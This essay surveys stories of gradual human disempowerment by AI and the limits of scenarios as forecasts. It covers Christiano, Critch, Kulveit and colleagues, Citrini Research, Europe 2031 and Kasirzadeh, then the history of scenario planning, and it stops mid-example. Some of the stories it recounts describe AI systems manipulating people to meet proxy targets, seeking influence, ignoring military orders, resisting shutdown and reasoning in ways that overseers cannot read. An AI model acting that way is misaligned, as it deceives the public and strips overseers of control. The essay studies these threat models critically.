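# Stories of gradual disempowerment by AI as a way of thinking about long-run risk, and their limits as forecasts

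## What is gradual disempowerment, and why is it told in stories?

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces the human participation they depended on. Ben Eisenpress used the phrase in 2024 as the title of a short popular article for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave it its present meaning in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argued that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing it. A version of the paper appeared later that year at the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, which defends a view rather than reporting a result, under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

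Writers on gradual disempowerment tend to present it as a story, such as a narrative with dated events, a memo from an imagined future, or a role-play. Their reasons for doing so come from the argument itself.

### The argument

Law, elections and conscience are the usual explanations for why large institutions treat ordinary people as tolerably as they do. Kulveit and colleagues add dependence. A firm needs workers and customers, a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a broadcaster needs an audience. People can put pressure on the institutions that need them by striking, emigrating, refusing to buy or fight, or switching off. This gives them an implicit form of control, alongside explicit ones such as voting and consumer choice, because the system would stall without them. Nobody designed this implicit control and no statute protects it, so its loss would be easy to miss.

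David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said in an interview with Rob Wiblin in August 2025, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He goes further and attributes liberal democracy to competition between states, in which countries that educated and empowered their citizens built better armies and richer economies. That is a strong reading of history, and the argument requires only that states' dependence on their citizens helped produce liberal democracy.

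AI then removes this dependence through competition. CBS News, in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, illustrates this with an invented firm called Hammer Co. The owner likes the staff and has known their families for years. But a rival buys robots that make hammers faster and for less money, and most customers want the cheapest hammer, so the owner must either dismiss everybody or go out of business. If this happens in every trade, people lose their wages, and with them much of their influence as consumers over what the economy produces.

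In culture, AI likewise replaces writers, musicians, advisers and even companions. Until now, people have created the ideas that spread and chosen which ones to pass on, which has somewhat limited how much a successful idea could harm the people who held it. Duvenaud worries that once machines produce much of the material and increasingly respond to one another, ideas that do nothing for people could thrive. AI also takes over the state's administration, law enforcement and fighting.

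None of this requires a machine to disobey. In AI research, alignment usually means getting a system to pursue the aims of the people who build or run it. By that standard the hammer robots are perfectly aligned, because the owner wanted cheap hammers and got them. The harm comes from the combined effect of many such choices, which nobody directs. An OpenAI employee, speaking in a personal capacity in a Harvard lecture that became Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, illustrates this with a company that does its research, contracts and investment almost without human labour. Each act of delegation there is sensible by itself, and the owners need not want to disempower anyone, including themselves.

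The three domains also affect one another through feedback loops, in which the result of a process acts on its own cause. A reinforcing loop strengthens the original change, and a balancing loop weakens it. In a reinforcing loop described by Kulveit and colleagues, companies that replace people with AI grow richer and spend some of the money on shaping policy and public opinion, and friendlier laws and attitudes then let them replace more people. The paper therefore gives little reason to hope that politics can protect jobs, or that culture can protect politics, because pressure in one domain spreads to the others. But balancing loops exist as well. Workers who lose their jobs still vote, and a frightened electorate may tax or restrict the machines. The argument holds only if the reinforcing loops are stronger than the balancing ones, which no one has measured, and the case that they will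 be rests on reasoning and historical analogy.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests what an early stage might look like. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects their human members' values less and less, then the work that shapes the economy and culture starts to drift from those values while humans are still nominally doing it. This is a conjecture that the study's data don't show.

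### A state that lives on AI profits

The argument rests mainly on the example of a state that gets its money from taxing AI companies. By contrast, a hypothetical country might raise 80 of every 100 units of revenue from people's wages and purchases. Its government therefore benefits financially when citizens are healthy, educated and employed. It would soon lose revenue if it ignored them, and a long general strike would ruin it.

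Now AI systems take over most paid work. Revenue from taxes on wages shrinks while the profits of the companies that own the systems grow, and the treasury taxes those profits instead, until 80 of every 100 units of revenue come from AI. No one has acted dishonestly, and the change may even look like good policy, since the money could pay everyone an income. But spending on schools no longer pays for itself through future taxes, and people without jobs can't reduce the treasury's revenue by striking. If the police and the army have automated too, the government no longer needs citizens to serve in them. Meanwhile, the finance ministry has a strong incentive to keep the AI companies growing.

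People in this country can still vote, but they have lost the leverage that discouraged the state from making their votes meaningless. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a state would have little reason to secure its citizens' representation, just as AI gives it new power to influence what they think and makes it harder for them to organise. Citizens with less representation can also do less to slow the next round of automation, which would further reduce their leverage.

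The nearest existing case is what political scientists call a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil instead of on its people's work. Kulveit told CBS News that such states tend to be authoritarian because they can do without most citizens' taxes and votes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, naming Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and adds that most people in such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. A better analogy is a rich oil monarchy whose subjects may live well but have no way to make the state keep it that way. Norway weakens the analogy, though, because it had a working democracy before it found oil and kept it afterwards.

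### How this differs from a takeover

In the older picture of AI catastrophe, a system or group of systems gains capabilities quickly, hides its aims, and moves against the people who could stop it. This plot has an adversary and, at least in retrospect, can be dated. It also suggests fairly concrete precautions, such as testing models for deception, restricting what they can reach, and keeping the ability to shut them down.

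In *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, Eisenpress describes a path "with no single dramatic moment", in which companies adopt AI managers and parties adopt AI strategists for fear of losing to rivals that do. His AI systems still grab power, because power helps with any open-ended goal, such as raising sales. Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that disempowerment can happen even if the AI systems have no ambition, and that shutting one down achieves nothing because the next firm is running another.

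Most people who worry about gradual disempowerment also worry about a fast AI takeover. Duvenaud, who used to lead a team that tested models for alignment at the AI company Anthropic, told Wiblin he thinks the most likely future is one in which society is partway through gradual disempowerment when alignment fails or a much faster takeover happens.

The endpoint differs as well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates permanent disempowerment from extinction and notes that people might remain numerous and prosperous throughout. Its two conditions are that people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and that they have permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it. The second condition matters because delegation by itself is harmless. Patients defer to surgeons and voters to civil servants, but they can change the arrangement if it goes badly.

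One of the main disagreements is whether ownership would preserve such a means. Some argue that it would, because the profits go to humans if humans own the machines. Duvenaud offers a counterexample in the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who held the land and the political connections and still missed most of the new wealth. He concedes that he has no decisive argument against a future in which people keep collecting a small share forever. Kulveit and colleagues are gloomier, and think permanent disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction, because keeping people alive and flourishing takes substantial resources. Several works, including *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), dispute the mechanism itself.

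### Why slow harm invites narrative

Unlike a takeover, gradual disempowerment might never produce an event dramatic enough to make the news. Rob Nixon, a literary scholar, described the same difficulty in environmental writing well before the AI debate. In Nieman Storyboard's *Slow violence and environmental storytelling*, he uses "slow violence" for harms such as toxic drift and soil erosion, which spread over years and places without ever producing a single explosive scene. He also gives examples of how storytellers get round this. Josh Fox's documentary *Gasland* is about groundwater contamination from gas drilling, which is almost impossible to film, so Fox shows householders setting fire to the water from their kitchen taps with a cigarette lighter.

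Hammer Co. is that kind of device, because it shows an economy-wide process through particular people and a moment of decision. But Fox filmed a tap that existed, while the hammer factory is made up, as is every scene in every story about a disempowered humanity. A vivid scene in one of these stories is therefore no evidence that what it shows happens in reality.

Stories would be less necessary if there were an agreed way to measure gradual disempowerment. Unemployment and climate change have standard measures, but Moon and Boudreaux (2026) found no widely accepted metric for the erosion of human decision-making. They propose some in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the research organisation RAND. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement settles a matter. On a committee of five that votes by majority, any three members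 are decisive. If AI systems hold two of the seats, a single human can carry a decision with their support, against the other two humans. Moon and Boudreaux would track how such coalitions are distributed, the size of the smallest ones, and who sits in them. They also model a case that a count of seats would miss, in which humans keep all five votes but an AI system chooses which options they vote on. The proposal is precise, but it dates from April 2026 and has not yet become a standard measure.

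Stories can also bring together the many causes of gradual disempowerment. The loop from profits to lobbying to law to more automation crosses fields that economists, political scientists and students of culture mostly study separately, but one character in a story can lose a job, vote and fall for a chatbot in the same week. *The Use of Scenarios*, a classic account from the Hudson Institute, the American think-tank that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn helped to found, lists this benefit of letting readers take in many interacting elements at once. It also lists the use of scenarios as artificial "case histories" where real ones are scarce, and there are no real ones for a society that has handed its economy to machines.

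### Scenario, forecast, fiction

The word "scenario" came from theatre and then film. According to *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018), the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it for the hypothetical war stories that Kahn was writing at RAND, and Kahn liked it because it emphasized making up a story rather than forecasting. Spaniol and Rowland collected 77 definitions from the planning literature and found more agreement than the field's own complaints suggest. A scenario is a plausible narrative about the future that deals with forces outside the user's control and belongs to a set of contrasting alternatives.

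The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel on climate science, defines a scenario similarly, as "a coherent, internally consistent, and plausible description of a possible future", and explicitly attaches no likelihood to it. Writers on AI use the term more loosely, and some add dates and probabilities. In this wider sense, a scenario is a description of one possible course of events, meant to be coherent and instructive, with or without a stated probability. A vignette, such as Hammer Co., is a short story or situation written for an experiment or as a small scenario.

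A forecast gives the probability of a defined future event, so that it can be scored once the outcome is known. "AI will hollow out democracy" is too vague to be a forecast, but "There is a 5 per cent chance that taxes on AI companies will supply more than half of this government's revenue in 2040" is one if "AI company" is defined.

A scenario is fiction in the sense that its events are invented, as Spaniol and Rowland say. But a novelist may set a story in a machine-run republic without explaining how it came about, whereas a scenario writer must give the reader a believable route from the present. Even a plausible scenario may be far from probable. The Hudson Institute text states that a scenario is "not used as a predictive device", and warns against considering only what seems plausible, since real history often seems implausible.

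We can ask whether a story of gradual disempowerment is accurate and whether it moves its readers. Neither guarantees the other, and readers can feel they have understood something whether or not the story is accurate. To judge its accuracy, we have to examine the mechanisms it describes and see what later happens, but researchers can test its effect on readers now.

The standard way to measure a story's effect on readers is a randomised survey experiment. Researchers assign people by chance to read the story or something else, then ask everyone the same questions. The groups should differ only by luck in everything except the text, so researchers attribute any gap in answers larger than luck would produce to the text. To compare studies that use different scales, they divide the gap by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary. If worry about AI is measured from 0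 to 100 with an SD of 25, and the story's readers average 55 while the others average 50, the effect is 5/25, or 0.2 SD. Social scientists conventionally call this small. If answers follow a bell curve, the average reader of the story is more worried than about 58 per cent of the comparison group, compared with 50 per cent if the story had no effect. If the comparison group reads an unrelated text, the result combines the effect of the story with that of the facts in it. To isolate the effect of the storytelling, the comparison group must read a plain account of the same facts.

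## What do the main stories say would happen?

The main stories of gradual disempowerment start with people in charge and AI helping them. They differ in what people hand over first and why they can't take it back later.

### Two older plots

The plot is much older than research on AI. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms while a worldwide Machine brings them air, food, music and conversation. They were not conquered, but gave up doing one thing after another because the Machine did it better. They also lost knowledge, until even the engineers understood only their own sections of the Machine. Vashti, who lectures on music, thinks her son Kuno half mad for wanting to walk on the surface. People like her approve when the authorities abolish the breathing masks that made such walks possible.

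Then small faults appear. The music picks up odd noises and the bathwater smells, and people complain to the committee in charge of repairs and then get used to the problems. Eventually the repair system itself needs repair. When the Machine stops, the people underground die, because nobody can mend it or live without it. They had lost the ability to save themselves long before, though no one in the story could have said when.

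In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), the machines work perfectly. Underhill sells household robots in a small town until a competitor arrives with the humanoids, whose directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They ruin his business, and he signs over his property in exchange for their services. To protect people, the humanoids stop them from driving or using kitchen knives, and eventually operate on the brains of those who remain unhappy. Their inventor tries to destroy the central computer that runs them but fails, partly because he had built it to keep bad people from tampering with it.

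Forster's characters lose the ability to do things for themselves, while Underhill is no longer allowed to. Most later stories about AI are closer to Forster's, because the machines rarely refuse an order, at least until very late.

### Good numbers, bad results

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote one of the first modern versions, *What failure looks like* (2019). It starts from a difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. If you want Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is of little use by itself for helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because you can't quickly measure whether you have succeeded. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, and Christiano expects it to widen the gap between what we can achieve on easily measured goals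 and what we can achieve on the rest.

Institutions will try to get round this with proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people care about. A city wants less crime, for example, but it can only measure the number of complaints and how safe residents say they feel. For a while, the easiest way to improve those numbers may be to prevent crimes. As AI systems get better at improving the numbers, they find other ways to keep doing it, such as hiding police failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens into a false sense of security.

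Christiano describes the same process in companies and legislatures. His example of investors is relevant to the dispute over whether people would stay in control if they owned the machines. The investors still own shares in very profitable companies, and some try to use the money to change the world. But they rely on advisers who have learned to make them feel that they are having an impact when they no longer affect anything.

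People do notice some of this. They improve the proxies and ban the worst abuses, which works for a time. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for human reasoning to repair, so people automate the repairs as well, and the repair systems pursue measurable targets of their own. Voters may demand reform without knowing what to reform. A state that sharply slows its use of AI falls behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people are getting richer, and educated observers can reasonably disagree about whether anything is wrong. Christiano thinks there may never be a single point when everyone recognises that things have gone badly wrong.

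In this story, people lose their own judgement as a means of influence. They keep their votes, shares and offices, but they base their decisions on information from systems that have learned what pleases them. The loss gradually becomes irreversible as human reasoning grows too weak to compete with the systems' manipulation.

The second half of Christiano's post is closer to a takeover story. Training may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well because doing so gains them more influence. They become dangerous once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then set off a cascade of failures. People might also lose control quietly, when a general gives an order and the automated army ignores it. Christiano offered both halves as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent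 alignment", whereas Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if it were solved.

### An economy that runs itself

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, shifted the focus from measurement to competition. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several versions of a story he calls the production web.

In one story, technology companies sell software that analyses a firm's cash flow, communications and office relationships, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can also manage their staff directly. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it. The most automated companies start trading mainly with one another because they negotiate faster. These companies include mines, builders, utilities and factories that can make almost anything, so together they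 soon have no need to buy from anyone else. Within a few years most of their human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

The companies still sell people plenty of cheap goods, so American competition law can't restrain them. That law mostly depends on showing that a company's conduct harms consumers, and these consumers are better off than ever. The companies also switch to digital currencies because human-managed banks are too slow, and auditors then can't trace their transactions. Board members can no longer tell whether their firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

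By the time everyone realises that the companies are pursuing objectives at odds with human survival, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. Since the companies no longer have to keep people happy, they stop trying to. They use up or destroy resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans die out.

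Critch then changes the details to show how little they matter. In one variant, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries loosen their rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or lose significance, and by the time anybody proposes a shutdown, carrying it out would mean civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. In a faster variant, which takes less than two years, automated organisations build millions of free houses and give homeowners cars and yachts to keep them from supporting regulation.

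These versions share what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends towards the same result no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter much who is in front. Persuading one walker to go elsewhere may be harder than persuading the whole group. Critch thinks the same could be true of AI, so aligning or switching off one system would achieve little while the pressure to produce remained.

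Competition explains why a company would dismiss its staff, but not why it would drain the water its shareholders drink. A company whose AI systems pursued its shareholders' interests could automate just as completely and trade in the same network of companies without harming them. Critch explains the harm by making the companies' true objectives "large and opaque networks of parameters", shaped by whatever earned money in the early days of the software. So his story does depend on misaligned AI, although the misalignment is spread over thousands of companies and no single one is responsible.

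### Losing the power to bargain

In "The Intelligence Curse", a series of essays from April 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe a scenario that doesn't depend on such objectives. The title adapts the "resource curse" of rentier states, but the scenario begins inside companies, which stop hiring junior staff because AI can do entry-level work. As the systems improve, companies dismiss people further up the hierarchy. Drago and Laine call this pyramid replacement.

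AI also changes what money can buy. Today, rich people still have to find talented people and persuade them to help, which gives talented people without capital a way to rise. If the rich can pay for machines to do the work instead, they need fewer allies, and outsiders have less to offer. Governments then lose their selfish reason to pay for hospitals and schools, as in the story of the state that lives on AI profits.

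In this account, even if the AI systems obey perfectly, the people who command them gain and everyone else loses the ability to make demands by withholding work. Drago and Laine don't treat the outcome as inevitable. They want developers to build tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them, to spread the technology widely, and to strengthen democratic institutions while citizens still have some leverage. The implied point of no return, which they don't date, comes when people have neither economic value nor any other way to force concessions.

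Laine had described a similar future, with dates up to 2040, in the February 2025 narrative "A History of the Future". Software and office work change in the 2020s, and robots extend automation to much physical work in the 2030s. The AI systems largely do what their operators want, so they do not revolt. Human labour still loses most of its economic importance, which favours people who already have capital or political power. Life is fairly comfortable in many respects, but most people could do little if that changed.

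Europe 2031 (2026), by Daan Juijn, Stan van Baarsen, Judith Dada and five others, applies the same reasoning to a continent. In its story, Europe loses its say over its own future because other powers stop needing what it has. The story starts with real events. According to its *Summary*, European leaders took the cheap Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as proof in early 2025 that computing power hardly mattered, and read OpenAI's disappointing GPT-5 as a sign that AI was a bubble. By mid-2026 Europe controls 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power and the United States controls 80 per cent.

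The invented part begins in August 2026. In 2027, somebody releases an open model capable of serious hacking, and criminals use it for a wave of ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. Germany and France have just proposed that critical public services use only European AI. The organisations that switched early have weaker defences, so they are the ones that pay. The wave eases only when the United States and China ban open frontier models, which leaves Europe more dependent on closed American models.

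In 2028, the United States makes the Netherlands restrict exports by ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of the machines that print advanced computer chips, and Europe negotiates nothing in return. A year later, computing power is so scarce that the United States rations it by country. Most of Europe is in the second tier, and its allocation from American cloud companies is halved. The EU considers trade retaliation, but too few member states vote for it. By 2030, the leading American AI company is buying failing European carmakers and turning their plants into robot factories, while rising welfare costs and a shrinking tax base push up French debt. In 2031, the White House demands control of ASML itself.

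The summary ends with Europe choosing between becoming an American protectorate, siding with China and withering alone. In The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, the EU gives in and becomes a permanent vassal of the United States. In both versions, Europe had already lost its chance to bargain by giving up things that others needed and asking for nothing in return.

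In this story, AI systems get harder to oversee but don't take power. In 2028 they stop reasoning in language that humans can read, which breaks the tools that regulators relied on. By 2031 a handful of people in San Francisco, Washington and Beijing are deciding humanity's future. For nearly everyone else, this concentration of human control counts as disempowerment.

### A crash and a collapse

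In the stories so far, most people could live quite well for years before anything went visibly wrong. In *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, by the investment analysts at Citrini Research and Alap Shah, they have about two years. It was published in February 2026 and written as a memo to investors from June 2028. By the memo's date, American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, has fallen 38 per cent from its October 2026 peak.

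The trouble starts with software. AI coding tools have become good enough that a large company can threaten to build its own version of a product it rents, and one purchasing manager gets a 30 per cent discount this way. Software suppliers lose money, cut staff and spend the savings on AI. Suppliers that charge per user lose more when their customers lay people off, since a customer that cuts 15 per cent of its workforce cancels 15 per cent of its licences.

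Consumers then get AI agents that shop for them. The agents compare every price, cancel forgotten subscriptions and look for ways to avoid card fees, which ruins businesses that relied on customers being busy or lazy. At first the layoffs raise profits and share prices. But the people who lost their jobs were also customers. One product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and as thousands of others do the same, wages fall for existing drivers.

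A typical recession limits itself. If builders have put up too many houses, they stop building, interest rates fall, and construction eventually resumes. Citrini's analysts argue that the recession in their memo wouldn't limit itself, because companies with weaker sales would buy more AI to cut costs. They give the example of a company that spends $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, then changes this to $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget quadruples while its total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million. They call this "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake", although a loop that reinforces itself is usually called positive.

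Citrini Research estimates in its memo that losing 2 per cent of white-collar jobs would cut discretionary spending (what people spend on things they could do without) by 3 to 4 per cent. But it also attributes about 75 per cent of such spending to white-collar workers. If the 2 per cent who lost their jobs were average spenders, discretionary spending would fall by only 1.5 per cent, even if they stopped buying anything. For it to fall by 3 to 4 per cent, the best paid would have to lose their jobs, or people who are still employed would have to cut back out of fear. Both happen in the memo, so the estimate depends on who is dismissed and how frightened the others are.

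The damage then spreads through finance. Lenders outside the banking system have made large loans to software companies, assuming that subscription revenue would continue. The companies default in 2027, and it emerges that much of the money came from life insurers investing households' savings. After a crash that November, people start to worry about mortgages, because banks had lent to well-paid people who have since lost that income. By mid-2028 mortgage defaults are rising but are still well below their 2008 level.

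The government is short of money too, with federal receipts 12 per cent below projections. It relies largely on taxing people's work, and labour's share of national income has fallen from 56 to 46 per cent in four years. Congress argues over taxing AI and paying displaced workers, and protesters blockade the offices of AI companies.

This is only partly a story of disempowerment. Workers lose their wages and hence their influence as consumers, but they can still vote in the coming presidential election, and the state wants them earning again. The memo uses the phrase "point of no return" for a Mastercard quarterly report in April 2027, after which investors accept that shopping agents are bypassing the card networks. That change may be irreversible for Mastercard's shareholders, but the analysts still hope that the country's policy response, though late and confused, might work. The claim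 that nothing would slow the loop drew the strongest criticism, including a reply from the trading firm Citadel Securities. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, summed up that reply as a charge of ignorance about macroeconomics.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, which a superintelligent system causes more or less directly, from an accumulative one. Her accumulative story also ends in a sudden crisis, but the damage builds for much longer. Many smaller harms weaken society's ability to recover, until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

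She illustrates this with the "perfect storm MISTER", a scenario set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Fabricated video and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into networks of household devices and use them to attack power grids. Democracies watch their citizens almost as closely as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and basic-income schemes have fallen short because companies resisted the taxes needed to pay for them.

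None of this would end civilisation by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. People riot, and after years of disinformation they don't believe the officials trying to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communications start making worse mistakes because conditions have changed so much. Governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and recovery may become impossible.

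People in this story lose several means of influence at once, including reliable information, privacy and work. This can happen without any AI system having goals. People direct much of the harm, and the rest comes from errors and from automated systems reacting to one another. The critical loss is of resilience, which happens at some unknown time before the blackout makes the collapse visible.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived and recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how fast COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to think a collapse would spread, but it is less clear why it would be permanent. Interconnected countries can also help each other, and most economies recovered from the pandemic.

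### Agreements and contradictions

In nearly all of these stories, people make choices that are sensible for them but bad in combination. Citrini's analysts describe companies that cut staff to survive, and Europe 2031 describes politicians who follow careful procedures. Anyone who refuses to join in tends to suffer for it. Cautious states fall behind in Christiano's story, as do strict regulators in Critch's. People also realize late what is happening, because prosperity, savings or comforting statistics hide it.

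These seven accounts share the premise that competition will force people to delegate faster than they can build safeguards, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Critch acknowledges this, suggesting that readers who find his stories easy to imagine probably do so because they find the market forces behind them realistic. Someone who doubts those forces could reject most of the stories together.

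The stories differ on whether life gets better or worse as people lose power, which affects how likely people are to resist. In Critch's fast version, people get free houses and think humanity has won the lottery. In Citrini's story, displaced professionals are desperate within months, and their protests make the news. Widespread poverty gives voters a strong reason to stop the process, so Citrini has to explain why it continues, and points to slow and divided politics. In Christiano's and Critch's stories, voters are content until it is too late, so their inaction needs less explanation. But both stories require the machines to keep providing plenty for years after people have lost the power to demand it.

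The stories also differ on the state's motives. Drago and Laine fear a government that no longer needs its people's earnings, whereas the government in Citrini's memo is in trouble because it depends on them. Both could be true at different times if the tax system changed in between. One rescue under discussion in the memo is a public claim on AI profits, which would fund payments to households. That would relieve Citrini's crisis, but it would also create the AI-funded state that Kulveit and colleagues warn about. Whether the measure would solve the problem or contribute to it depends on which story is closer to what happens, and on how firmly the law entitles citizens to the money.

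Critch and Europe 2031 also conflict over speed. Critch would like to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level, to protect everyone from the race. Europe 2031 calls for Europe to compete harder, to protect itself from the rest of the world, with massive investment in computing power and labour laws that help firms adopt AI faster. If Europe followed this advice, it might keep its influence while helping to build something like the production web. If it slowed down alone, it might end up like the Europe in the scenario. Europe 2031 also expresses the hope that a coalition of middle powers could mediate between the United States and China, which is the part of its plan that Critch's argument would support.

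The stories disagree most about who holds power at the end. A small group of people holds it in Europe 2031 and, broadly, in Drago and Laine's essays. No person holds it in the first half of Christiano's story or in Critch's production web, and there is little left to control in Kasirzadeh's collapse. Solving alignment would help a great deal in Christiano's story and probably in Critch's. It would not help the workers in Citrini's memo, because the AI systems that replace them already do exactly what employers ask.

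No author gives a probability for the whole sequence. Christiano says any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be "highly unlikely", though he thinks the general danger is serious.

| Story | Time span | Main mechanism | Role of misaligned AI | Point of no return | Probability claimed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, first half (2019) | Undated, gradual | Institutions optimise measurable proxies that come apart from what people want | Central: systems pursue the proxy | No clear moment; human reasoning slowly becomes too weak to correct the system | No |
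| Critch, production web (2021) | Undated; under two years in the fastest version | Competition drives companies to automate and trade among themselves | Needed, but spread over many companies | People can't stop facilities that are well defended and that they depend on | No |
| Kasirzadeh, perfect storm (2024) | Late 2020s to 2040 | Many harms weaken society until a shock brings it down | Not needed; misuse and errors are enough | An unknown threshold of fragility, revealed by a cyberattack | No |
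| Drago and Laine, "The Intelligence Curse" (2025) | Undated | Powerful actors stop needing people and stop investing in them | Not needed | When people have no leverage left, economic or political | No |
| Laine, "A History of the Future" (2025) | 2025 to 2040 | Automation removes the value of human labour and favours existing capital | Small; systems largely obey | No single moment | No |
| Citrini Research (2026) | 2026 to June 2028 | Layoffs cut spending, and weaker sales lead firms to automate more | None | Said only of Mastercard's report of April 2027; policy could still work | No; "a scenario, not a prediction" |
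| Europe 2031 (2026) | January 2025 to March 2031 | Europe becomes dependent on foreign AI and gives away its leverage | Secondary; AI becomes harder to oversee | By the ultimatum over ASML in 2031, after years of lost leverage | No; "not meant to be a prediction" |

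## How are such scenarios made, and what are they for?

People write scenarios for many reasons besides prediction, and the purpose largely determines the method. A company deciding whether to build a refinery needs to compare several possible futures. A researcher who wants to know whether AI could escape human control within three years describes one possible future month by month. A group that wants a treaty may start by assuming the treaty exists and work out what would have to happen first.

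### From nuclear war to oil prices

Kahn wrote about nuclear war, which nobody could study from past cases. In *On Thermonuclear War* he worked through hypothetical wars between the United States and the Soviet Union. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* describes how he estimated the casualties and then asked how ordinary people would live and rebuild afterwards, down to the rationing of food. He relied on technical knowledge of weapons and assumptions about how leaders behave. According to the Hudson Institute text, decision-makers in a scenario should act as the audience believes such people would. The events can therefore be very odd, as long as people react to them believably.

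Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell took up the method and sent their first oil-price scenarios to senior executives by mid-1971. Around the same time, according to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell brought in Pierre Wack, a former magazine editor, to get those executives to pay attention. Wack (1985) recalled in *Scenarios* that forecasts had served companies reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that from the early 1970s their errors became more frequent and sometimes enormous. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Romani and Van de Putte, 2005) repeats his complaint that forecasts tend to fail when people need them most. This happens because a forecast that extends past trends works only until something important changes.

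Wack instead separated what planners could know about the future from what they couldn't. He called what they could know predetermined elements, meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences haven't arrived yet. For example, everyone who will turn 21 in 2046 has already been born, so a university can treat their number as nearly fixed. The scenarios should differ on what remains uncertain.

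Scenarios should also differ from each other in many ways at once. Futurescreening (2015), summarising research on Wack's papers, contrasts this with sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst changes only one number, such as demand. Demand never changes by itself, because prices, investment and politics change with it.

People often credit scenario planning with helping Shell get through the 1970s oil shock better than its rivals, though *Scenario planning*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, reports this only as a claim. Most companies that write scenarios find it hard to base real decisions on them, according to strategy+business.

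### The two-axis matrix

The best-known method comes from Peter Schwartz, who later ran Shell's scenario team. Planners first choose a question, then list the forces that bear on it and set aside the predetermined ones. They draw the two most important remaining uncertainties as crossing axes and write a short, internally consistent story for each of the four resulting combinations.

In *Agentic AI orchestration of heterogeneous economic models*, Golden, Indelicato and colleagues (2026) applied the recipe to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz earlier that year. They made a grid of four stories by crossing how long the strait would stay shut with how far the fighting would spread. They added a fifth, in which the war destroys desalination plants and oil terminals around the Gulf, because it mattered but didn't fit the grid. Then they ran all five through existing economic models. In one model,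 oil prices rose most in the long but contained closure (60.5 per cent) and least in the fifth and most destructive story (48.4 per cent), so an analyst who had looked only at the most destructive story would have missed the largest price rise.

Two axes of uncertainty are often too few for AI. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six uncertainties into five narratives. It leaves out anything the government might do, so that officials can add a policy to each future and ask what it would change. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think-tank, has the same purpose. Its five futures range from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones.

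As an invented example of the method, suppose a national tax office wants to know how far to automate its decisions over the next ten years. Tax returns already arrive electronically, and a third of the experienced assessors will reach retirement age within the decade, so every story includes both facts. The price of AI, its accuracy, the law and taxpayers' own use of AI are uncertain. The planners choose two uncertainties that the office can't settle itself and that affect whether taxpayers keep any power over the result. One is whether AI systems will give reasons that a person can check, and the other is whether the courts will require a human official to hear appeals.

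| | Courts insist on a human official | Courts accept automated appeals |
|---|---|---|
| **People can check the system's reasons** | The second opinion | The polite machine |
| **People can't check them** | The signature | The settlement |

In each future it is 2036, and a baker called Ana gets a bill for an extra €4,000.

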